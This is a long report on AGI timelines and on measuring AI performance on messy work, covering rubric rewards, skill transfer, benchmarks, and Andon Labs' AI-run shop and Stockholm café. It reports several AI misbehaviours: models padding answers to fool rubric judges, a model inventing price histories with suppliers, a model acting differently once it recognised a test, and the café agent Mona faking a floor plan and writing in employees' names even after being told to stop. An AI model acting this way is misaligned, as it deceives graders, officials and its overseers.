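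*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this last problem in AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then scored the proposals again. Before the discussion, their preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only the preferences they felt strongly about, and to 77% in the final benchmark, which included only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. A model trained on the raw scores is therefore trained partly on noise. The same figures also help the case for AGI arriving soon, since AGI only has to match people, and the human standard is low on questions where experts hardly agree.

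### Grading without an answer key

Developers can now train models on some of this work by having another model do the marking. Someone writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights, and a judge model decides whether an answer meets each one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a rubric for the engineer's design document gives 3 points for estimating the cost, 2 for naming the main risk and 1 for explaining how to undo the change. A document that does only the first and last earns 4/6, or 0.67. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that training on problems with one right answer is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion.

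The method has spread quickly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites uses in medicine, science, the humanities and agent training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment that rewarded checkable problems by their answers and open-ended questions by rubric. This combination worked better than either kind of reward alone. The second premise is therefore too strong if it means that reinforcement learning cannot be used at all without an answer key.

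The model may learn to please the judge instead of doing better work. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* mentions models that padded their answers with long self-evaluations to fool the grader, and notes that researchers have hardly tested how well rubrics resist such tricks. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a judge to study the problem under controlled conditions.

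*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect this. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from a different model family scores the same answers as the training judge. The gap between their scores stays constant if one judge is just more lenient, but if it widens, the model is probably learning the training judge's preferences. The stronger judge can also be wrong, so a widening gap shows only that something has changed, and the method would miss any flaw that both judges share.

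Rubrics would help our engineer most with the vague goal, because writing one forces somebody to decide what counts as success. They would help less with her other problems, because the judge model has no information about the awkward customer unless someone provides it, can't predict what the catalogue will look like in two years, and can only judge whether code is clean by one reviewer's taste.

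AI companies are nonetheless advertising progress on taste. Anthropic described its Opus 4.7 model as "more tasteful", and a spokesperson told Axios for *AI's taste test* (2026) that the model's work was closer to what an experienced practitioner would consider great. Anthropic is praising its own product, but one would also expect such claims if developers were working directly on judgment.

A different reply is that some tasks look impossible to check only because models are still so bad at them. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) reports a test in which 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each tried three times to reproduce an experiment from a well-known AI safety paper. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when judged only on whether the reproduction was correct, but scores against a list of 14 requirements had been improving since GPT-3.5. In 2023 such a list would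 have been useless for training, because the attempts were too far from correct for it to separate better ones from worse ones.

Progress on research ideas could be building up unseen in the same way, but the example doesn't show that it is. The experiment was already published, so the person writing the 14 requirements knew what a correct version looked like. Nobody knows that when judging a new idea or a two-year-old company's strategy.

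### How much skill transfers

When reasoning models appeared in late 2024, many people in the industry hoped the third premise was false. Training models to follow instructions had generalized well, so training them to reason about mathematics and code might make them better at everything. According to 80,000 Hours, this mostly didn't happen in 2025. The new models were much better at mathematics, logic and coding, but they still couldn't book a flight or organize an event. A senior employee of one AI company said this had lengthened his timelines, because it basically ruled out one plausible route to very fast progress.

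By February 2026 agents had become far more useful and timelines were shortening again. 80,000 Hours had argued in January that any such improvement would come from training models directly on this kind of autonomous work, with little transfer from other tasks. If so, progress on messy work depends on how many kinds of it developers can build training for. Models would improve more slowly than if training on mathematics also made them better at messy work, but they would still improve.

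In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) report experiments on smaller models. They tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other fields. The training method seemed to make the difference. Training one model on mathematics alone by reinforcement learning raised its average score on four tests that need little reasoning from 45.7% to 53.2%, while training the same model to copy worked solutions lowered its average to 21.1%.

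Those four tests, which covered things like answering questions about a conversation, all have answers that can be marked right or wrong. The result therefore shows transfer from one kind of checkable task to another, which isn't enough to support the reply to the third premise. More than half of the total gain also came from a single test.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the real question. The researchers trained copies of a small model, each on 5,000 prompts, varying the type of prompt and the source of the reward. Some copies solved mathematics problems that a program marked. Others answered open-ended chat prompts, and a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) scored the replies. The last two columns of the table show how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of a reference model.

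| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, marked by a program | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Chat, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Mathematics training improved conversation by 45% as much as chat training did on one test and 71% as much on the other. But a model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, drawn from many fields, did no better at conversation than the one trained on mathematics. Chat training raised the mathematics score nearly as much as mathematics training did.

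These results support the third premise and weaken the second. Training only on checkable tasks leaves a large gap on open-ended work, but training directly on that work closes much of the gap with little loss elsewhere. Yin and colleagues also found that conversation kept improving as they added chat prompts, which is weak evidence against Ruthenis's prediction of a one-off gain. All of these results come from small models writing single replies, with another model as judge, and writing a pleasant chat reply is very different from making a good decision about a database.

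The evidence on leading models' judgment is less encouraging. Baig and colleagues asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals. On the 92 pairs where the team estimated that researchers agree 77% of the time, Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, with 60%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near the 50% expected from guessing, though both were among the best models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten points. Fable 5 scored 69% when the two proposals answered different research questions, so part of the weakness may come from how models compare two answers to the same question.

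### Half a job

The fourth premise turns a weakness of AI into a limit on its economic effect. In Todd's example, coding is half of an engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster. In a 40-hour week, the 20 hours of coding shrink to 2, the other 20 hours stay as they were, and a week's output now takes 22 hours. The engineer produces 40/22, or about 1.8 times as much as before. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the job by a factor s, output rises by a factor of

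1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. Newman made the same point in January 2025, adding that doing half the job a thousand times faster would not quite double the output.

Surveys give very different values for p. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), developers estimated that they spent 29% of the week writing code, 14% debugging and 10% running tests, or 53% in total, and another 17% in meetings. In *Time Warp* (2025), a survey of Microsoft developers, coding took only about 11% of the week and debugging 9%. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which collects several such studies, cites one that puts coding above 60%, defined broadly to include debugging and refactoring (tidying up existing code).

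| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Output if AI makes it 10 times faster | Output if it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

Todd's threshold for a possible acceleration of AI research was that tools make researchers more than twice as productive. Speeding up half of their work would leave the gain just short of that threshold, while speeding up 60% would exceed it. The argument is weak because the result depends on whether debugging counts as coding.

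The calculation also assumes that AI does nothing for the rest of the job. If it made the other half of the week just 1.5 times faster, by summarising meetings or finding that forgotten customer, the engineer's output would rise from 1.8 to 2.6 times the original. Without that help, going from ten times to a thousand times faster at coding would raise output only to 2 times the original. Small gains on messy work can therefore raise output more than much larger gains on tidy work. Sceptics are right to focus on the messy work, but modest progress on it would weaken their conclusion.

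People also change how they work when part of it becomes much faster. Instead of holding three meetings about which design to use, a team can have AI build all three and try them. Some of the hours spent outside coding exist only because coding used to take so long. But some of the hours that the engineer records as coding are ill-defined too, since they include decisions about structure that her reviewers will argue over. The time-use surveys here measure activities, not how much of a job lacks a clear test of success.

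### Splitting long projects into short tasks

Todd's other reply in 2025 was that long tasks are made up of short ones. A model that can make a plan, carry out each step and check the result might manage a year's work without any special skill at year-long projects.

Newman answered this from experience in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* (Second Thoughts, late 2025). When he finishes one piece of a large program, he has also learned something about the problem, perhaps found a useful way to test the code, and picked up a hint that, with twenty others, will make him rethink the design. If a separate agent does each piece and then forgets it, everything it learned along the way is lost.

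Newman compared two of his own projects. The first version of Google Docs took three people about four months. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they arose. Scalyr, a company whose software searched huge volumes of computer logs, took about 100 person-years. Midway through, it lost its largest customer. After months of discussion, the team decided that its real advantage was processing data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original plan, and spent years rebuilding around that. Newman thinks the habits that worked on the first project would have hindered the second. METR's task suite can't show whether he is right because, as METR (2026) acknowledges, all of its tasks are self-contained, while most months-long work requires collaboration.

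Newman concluded that AI will not fully automate software engineering until it can handle projects of 100 person-years. Starting from a horizon of two hours, he counted about 16 doublings, which would take until the start of 2035 if each takes seven months, or until the early 2030s if each takes four. METR's newer estimate is a horizon of one working week in November 2026, which leaves about 12 doublings and changes the dates to early 2034 and the end of 2030. He expected real-world conditions to add delay. His bar may be too high for automated AI research. A reader who works on language models replied that research projects in the field typically last three or four months and rarely more than nine.

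Greenblatt's results show that splitting works when tests preserve much of what one step needs from another. His agents made months of progress on very large programs because, if a change in one place broke something elsewhere, the next test run revealed it. Newman's team could not have learned from a test that it should change what Scalyr was selling. Tests were also less help on the small research projects that Greenblatt tried to automate. There, the agents managed pieces that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, and poor judgment was the biggest obstacle.

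He often made up for that by having the agents do far more work than a person with better judgment would have needed to do. This is wasteful, but it gets cheaper as the cost of running models falls, and it leaves the human with less to do. In his large software projects, the agents did months of work from an hour or two of written guidance and some reminders. AI that needs that much help is still a tool in the sceptics' sense, but one person can direct a great deal of it.

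## How well AI does whole jobs

Greenblatt's agents had tests to run and a person to remind them of the priorities. Several groups have tried to measure how AI does with less help, on work closer to what employers and clients pay for. The tasks range from single pieces of office work to running a real café, and AI generally does worse as the work gets closer to a whole job.

### Single pieces of work

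OpenAI built a test called *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks with their instructions and reference files. In the original study, experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which, and explained their preference in writing.

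When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the best models beat the professional about 40% of the time, according to Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode. By July 2026, graders preferred the professional's work to that of Anthropic's Fable 5 less than 5% of the time.

The later graders, however, were AI models. Wiblin suspects that human experts would have been less generous, but points out that less than a year earlier, AI graders had preferred the human work. The models have clearly improved a lot, even if 95% is too high.

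GDPval also leaves out much of what makes a job hard. Before the model gets a task, somebody has decided what needs doing, written it down and collected the relevant files.

### Paid commissions

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had already done for pay. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built it with the data company Scale AI. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. An average project therefore took a professional about 25 hours and cost about $580. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

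The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a project in which a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a differently cut stone, with a 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional. Another client wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude shape with no surface detail.

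The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Fable 5 scored 15.8% in July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports a score of 41.3% for that model, which was released in November.

Some of the increase up to July came from a better setup rather than better models. The newer agents had up to 24 hours for each project and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised their work and sent it back for changes until the work passed or the budget ran out. An employer could use the same setup, so the improvement is real.

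The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI could replace the human judges. It adjusted an AI judge to match human verdicts on older models, then tried it on two newer ones. The AI judge gave scores of 17.9% to GPT-5.5 and 18.8% to Claude Opus 4.8, while human judges gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at it, and current models are poor at operating the software needed to do that. If GDPval's AI graders have a similar bias, its scores show which models are better but exaggerate how good they are.

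The 41.3% could be inflated too, because Anthropic's table does not identify the judges. If an AI judge inflated it as much, the true figure would be between 14% and 18%. But the previous version, Fable 5.1, scores 17.9% in the same table, close to the 15.8% that human judges gave Fable 5, so the two sets of scores seem to be on roughly the same scale.

A higher success rate also changes whether using the AI makes financial sense. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt cost that much, each acceptable project would cost about $950 at a success rate of 15.8%, which is more than the professional charged on average. At a success rate of 41.3%, it would cost about $360. Someone would still have to check the work, and neither figure includes that cost.

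### A month of office work and a year of vending

AA-Briefcase, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is closer to an office job. Wiblin describes it as a test of a month's work in areas such as product management and industry strategy. The model has to search thousands of disorganised files and balance people's conflicting demands. When the test launched in mid-2026, Fable 5 came first but met all of a task's requirements only about 3% of the time.

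In November, Anthropic reported 66.1% for Fable 5.2 on version 1.1 of the test. This is a rubric score, which gives credit for partly finished work, so it can be much higher than the share of jobs completed in full. If a model had a 66% chance of meeting each of eight requirements, independently, it would meet all eight less than 4% of the time. A manager who wants to send the work straight to a client will care more about the share completed in full than about the rubric score, which matters more to a manager who can finish the work.

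Vending-Bench 2 tests AI agents on a whole job, running a simulated vending machine business. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that studies what goes wrong when AI agents run businesses, created the test. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices, and deals with late deliveries and refund requests. The score is the bank balance at the end, so no judge is needed.

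*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reports that in the original version every model had some runs that failed because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on tangents from which it rarely recovered. According to Wiblin, models were ending the year with about $1,000 in the summer of 2025. A year later they were making around $10,000, and Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard then showed an average of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, about four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

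Newer models haven't always done better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, while the older Opus 5 averaged $11,182. Wiblin attributes some of these declines to ethical training, since ruthless tactics earn more money in this game. That can't fully explain this result, because Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with suppliers and still made less than Opus 5.

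Fable 5.2 came only twelfth because it recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. Its low score may reflect how it behaves in tests more than how it would run a business.

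### AI in charge of real projects

In the AI Village, groups of models attempt real-world tasks such as raising money for charity or organising an event. Wiblin lists the results over one to two years: $2,000 raised for charity, an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended, $200 of merchandise sold, 39 participants recruited for an experiment and 98 newsletter subscribers. Early models lost track of what they were doing unless people stepped in. Later ones were much better but spent too long planning. The goals, models and equipment kept changing, so the early and late results can't be compared directly.

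Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of two businesses with human staff. For one of them, it signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Wiblin reports that the bank balance fell from $94,000 at the opening to $64,000 about three months later, mostly because of rent. The shop still had not made a profit in August, when The Next Web published *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

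Luna was slow to recommend the dismissal in that headline. It had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissing the worker only after Andon Labs told it to search its own records for the policy. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was far from the best model available by then.

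### The café in Stockholm

The other business is a café in Stockholm, which opened in April 2026. Its manager is an agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini. Andon Labs told Mona to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself.

Mona began well. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona read the lease and listed tasks in order of priority, including the food registration and the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. It advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two baristas, whom it manages through Slack. It arranged the electricity and internet and opened accounts with wholesalers. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. In its first two weeks, the café took 44,000 kronor, or more than $4,000.

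Mona had trouble with the daily routine. In the same two weeks, it missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadline five times and had to pay for emergency deliveries. It placed ten orders with another supplier within 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. There was too much bread on some days and none on others, when the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

Mona also bought 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff explained this, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they told it the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were going bad too quickly, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). The baristas displayed the oddest purchases on a shelf for customers to see, along with 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves.

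Some of Mona's mistakes were more serious. It made up the café's floor plan when it applied for outdoor seating. It wrote to the alcohol licensing office in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a person. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did so again under another employee's name.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the repeat purchases on Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. She said in an interview that Mona lost access to old orders once they dropped out of the window (reported by Landymore, 2026, in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). This may not explain everything, because the original Vending-Bench experiments found no clear link between a model's breakdown and the moment its context window filled up. A perfect record of past orders also might not stop an agent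 from buying eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

By June, Andon Labs had switched Mona to GPT-5.5 to compare it with its previous model. In Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a barista said Mona had become much stricter, checking the stock down to the last box and asking why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. When the reporter visited, most of the menu was unavailable, including cinnamon buns, which Mona hadn't ordered. The reporter also learned that Mona had booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and had scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday when the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes.

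A screen in the Stockholm café run by the AI Mona showed that 18,486 of the original 300,000 kronor remained. The café was still losing money in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that there were fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more.

The losses alone don't prove much. The early ones include setup costs, many cafés with human managers fail within a few years, and Andon Labs did not open a second café with a human manager for comparison. It says the café is an experiment to expose failures, not a commercial venture. The individual mistakes are better evidence. Most of Mona's decisions made some sense as a response to one problem, such as rotting tomatoes, but in making them Mona missed something that anyone in the room would know. The consequences,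 such as a missing sandwich or a crate of eggs, often appeared days later.

### Is the gap closing?

AI has improved at nearly everything in this section, but it could be improving even faster on clean tasks, so the gap between the two may be growing. Wiblin says that whether the gap is shrinking is one of the handful of most important questions for predicting when AI will have large effects on society, and that we can't answer it with any existing test.

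GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are hard to compare mainly because they lack a common unit, even though both report percentages. The table shows three measures of the improvement between the earliest and latest scores given above. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| Test | Earliest score | Latest score | Points gained | Score multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
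|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 40% | 95% | 55 | 2.4 | 29 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 41.3% | 39 | 17 | 27 |

AI gained more points on GDPval, the cleaner test, than on the Remote Labor Index. But its score grew by a factor seven times as large on the Remote Labor Index, and its improvement in odds was almost equal on the two. These comparisons are rough because the dates differ and GDPval's graders changed, but even with better data, we would still have to choose which measure to use. Adding Vending-Bench 2 makes the comparison harder because its scores are in dollars.

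METR's unit, hours of human work, can only be used to compare AI's performance on different kinds of work if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that this isn't true of freelance projects. Success rates on the Remote Labor Index were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Freelance work therefore has no meaningful time horizon to compare with the one for software.

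A combined index such as Epoch AI's gives each model a single ability score, so it can't settle the dispute over whether clean and messy work depend on different abilities that grow at different rates. Comparing AI with people on each job would be more informative, but few of these tests have a good human baseline. For example, the $63,000 figure on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong strategy could earn, rather than the result of a person running the machine.

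The best evidence comes from comparisons that use a single measure, but their results conflict. Kwa and colleagues' results on messier tasks suggest a constant gap, while Naam's figures for OpenAI's internal work suggest a widening one.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. This weakens one version of the argument from ill-defined work, which holds that AI can improve only where a program can check the answer, and so implies slow progress on all work of this kind. No program can tell whether a client would accept a ring, yet AI improved quickly on this test. If the odds of success kept growing at the same rate, the score would pass 90% around September 2027.

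The speed is partly an effect of how such tests work. A large improvement barely changes the score while models are far too weak for most projects, but a similar improvement raises it a lot once they are close to being able to do the typical project. The last few projects may also be hard for unusual reasons, so the extrapolation to 90% is unreliable.

Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1, but a better ability to interpret images and more skill with design software could explain much of that rise without any great improvement in judgment. Many of the projects are visual, and Anthropic calls Fable 5.2 its best model for designing objects. Between the two versions, the score on a test of reading charts rose from 44.8% to 73.4%, while the rubric score on AA-Briefcase, where the difficulty lies in disorganised files and conflicting demands, rose only from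 61.5% to 66.1%.

AA-Briefcase also rates models by comparing two models' work, and this measure is more favorable to Fable 5.2. The rating rose from 1669 to 1785. If it works like a chess rating, graders would prefer the newer model's work about two times in three. Yet Opus 5.5 has a higher rating than Fable 5.2 and a lower rubric score, so even on a single test, which model ranks higher depends on the measure.

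Freelance projects also differ from most jobs in that the client writes a brief, supplies the files and accepts or rejects one finished product. A freelancer hired to redesign a ring, for example, didn't have to notice that it needed redesigning. This leaves a narrower objection, that AI will be slow to learn to run something for months when nobody has written the brief.

There is some evidence against that too. Before the shop and the café, Andon Labs and Anthropic had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, where it lost money and staff talked it into selling metal cubes at a loss. In a second phase, with newer models, sales rose and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, according to The Next Web, though the agent remained naive about contracts and impostors. But it also had new tools for tracking customers and stock, which made the job less messy.

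The newest models have had only a brief trial. In December 2026, Andon Labs published results from its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. One business offered funeral programmes within a day, made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, although it sold nothing, because such a short contest rewards caution. Few people could start a profitable company in 77 hours either.

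## Abilities said to be missing: learning on the job, perception and original ideas

In 2025, sceptics argued that AGI needs several abilities that current methods might never supply, including continual learning, good perception and original ideas. Continual learning means improving with experience. Most people who run a business know it far better after three months than after 77 hours, but AI models do not improve in this way. Their parameters stay fixed after training, and they begin each session with only that training and whatever notes and files someone gives them.

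### The saxophone lesson

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews leading AI researchers, made an influential case for the importance of continual learning in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent probably more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show by tidying automatic transcripts, picking clips for social media and drafting essays with him. These are short, self-contained tasks with text as both input and output, so they ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. He accepted that a model might start out better than the average person. However, his human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, while the models did not improve.

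He compared this to teaching the saxophone without letting anyone practise. A student tries once and makes a mistake, so the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker and fails, and the teacher adds to the notes. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become. Patel thought users of AI were in the teacher's position because they could only write better instructions.

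Models do learn within a session. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved, but it lost everything it had learned when the session ended. Coding agents try to avoid this by summarising a long session and continuing from the summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would then undo improvements that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for them. He concluded that if AI progress had stopped that June, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even if progress stopped, companies could collect enough data to automate such jobs within five years.

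In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz replied that much of this was a failure to use the tools well. Patel could start each session by giving the model a collection of his past rewrites, and a programmer can explain an optimisation in a code comment for the model to see. Mowshowitz also thought the comparison with employees was unfair, because people get years of training and hardly anyone had put that kind of effort into preparing a model for one job. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and about four years of residency, and many other employees cost their employers more than they bring in for years.

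The businesses run by Andon Labs suggest that notes help less than Mowshowitz hoped. Luna, the AI shop manager, lost track of an attendance policy it had written and kept on file. A human manager would probably have remembered that the policy existed. Notes may have helped more at the shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, but the agent there got newer models along with its new record-keeping tools.

### Training every skill in advance

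By the end of 2025, AI companies were buying practice environments to train models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that this should puzzle anyone who expected AGI soon. He reasoned that such training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, since people don't practise every program they might ever need, and that AGI is not close if models won't soon learn this way.

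Patel illustrated the problem with a dinner conversation. A biologist said part of her work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that classifying images was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do it. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because it isn't worth building a training program for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for its next small task. People are valuable because someone can explain such a task to them in a few words and they work out the rest.

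An obvious reply is that training a skill once and copying it to every user is cheaper than training each copy separately. Patel agreed that this is true of using a browser, because millions of users share the cost. But a model trained on one laboratory's slides benefits only that laboratory, and he thought people underestimated how much of most jobs consists of such specific knowledge.

The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that skills trained in advance might be enough to automate AI research, and that the automated researchers might then discover how to make models learn on the job. Patel found this very implausible, because people had been looking for such a method for most of a century and the automated researchers would lack learning abilities that children have. He added that a company about to automate AI research would have no need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides.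 That last argument is weak, because a company can expect to automate research in a few years and still want to sell consultants a model that makes slides in the meantime.

### The dates, and two replies

In June 2025 Patel named two dates at which he would take an even bet:

- By 2028, AI will do a small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. This includes tracking down receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices.
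- By 2032, AI will learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. An AI video editor would know his preferences after six months as well as a human editor would.

In December he predicted that companies would release early versions of continual learning in 2026, and that reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that he and Patel seriously disagreed only about the second date, which he put at the end of 2028. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer at about the time Patel expected it to do taxes. Algorithms would then improve so quickly that a discovery that had seemed likely in 2032 would arrive by the end of 2028. Continual learning could also start crudely, with developers retraining a model every week, and later every day, on data that includes its recent work. Almost all of the four-year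 gap between the forecasts therefore comes from the software feedback loop, and anyone who doubts the loop has little reason to prefer Kokotajlo's date.

Greenblatt agreed with much of Patel's essay but not with his claim that reinforcement learning is fundamentally unlike the way people learn. He guessed that people at work mostly find out from a colleague or from the result itself that something went well or badly, and then adjust. A developer could train an AI in the same way. This would currently work less well because AI is worse at judging its own work reliably, even when training rewards it for getting a good verdict, and because it improves less from each example (it has lower sample efficiency). He considered both to be differences of degree, and both were shrinking.

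Greenblatt also pointed out that human sample efficiency is a high standard. He estimated that a human brain does roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon. If a model could learn as much as a person from each experience, using no more computation than a brain, one such training run would give it more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning and make it far more capable than any human. He therefore expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as the best humans. It would compensate by using more data and computing power and by copying each lesson to every user. Patel agrees that an AI which learned like a person and merged the lessons of all its copies might soon become superintelligent, so his 2032 milestone may be well beyond AGI.

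Other researchers complain more broadly that models generalise badly, meaning that they need huge numbers of examples and then struggle with anything unlike them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He guessed that a system that could learn as people do was five to twenty years away. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this ability, defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 passed the target score on the first set of puzzles, but only by using far more computing power than the contest allowed. LeCun thinks that language models are the wrong kind of system, and left Meta to work on models that learn how the physical world behaves.

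### Useful agents arrived anyway

*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) quotes Patel's October 2025 interview with Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI. Karpathy said that agents "just don't work". They lacked continual learning and couldn't use computers properly, and he expected fixing all this to take about a decade. When he tried coding agents on a small program of his own with an unusual structure, they kept misinterpreting it because they relied too heavily on memorized patterns of how people normally write such code.

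Two months later Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5, and tens of thousands of programmers were finding that it could work on a sizeable project unsupervised. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made any progress on continual learning in those two months. The best explanation he has found is that more data and computing power made each step more reliable, until handing over a well-specified task was quicker than doing it yourself.

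Karpathy's change of mind was narrower than it sounds. In October he was describing an agent that could replace an employee or an intern, and Willison noted at the time that good coding agents already existed. But the events of that winter still refute the idea that agents would be of little practical use until they could learn on the job. They also support Greenblatt's earlier remark that other problems were holding AI back in most useful tasks, usually that the models were bad agents or got confused.

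Patel's revenue forecast also now looks too cautious. In December 2025 he expected that by 2030 AI companies would start earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year and continual learning would have progressed significantly. According to Wiblin, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course in July 2026 to reach a combined annual revenue rate of more than $200 billion by the end of that year.

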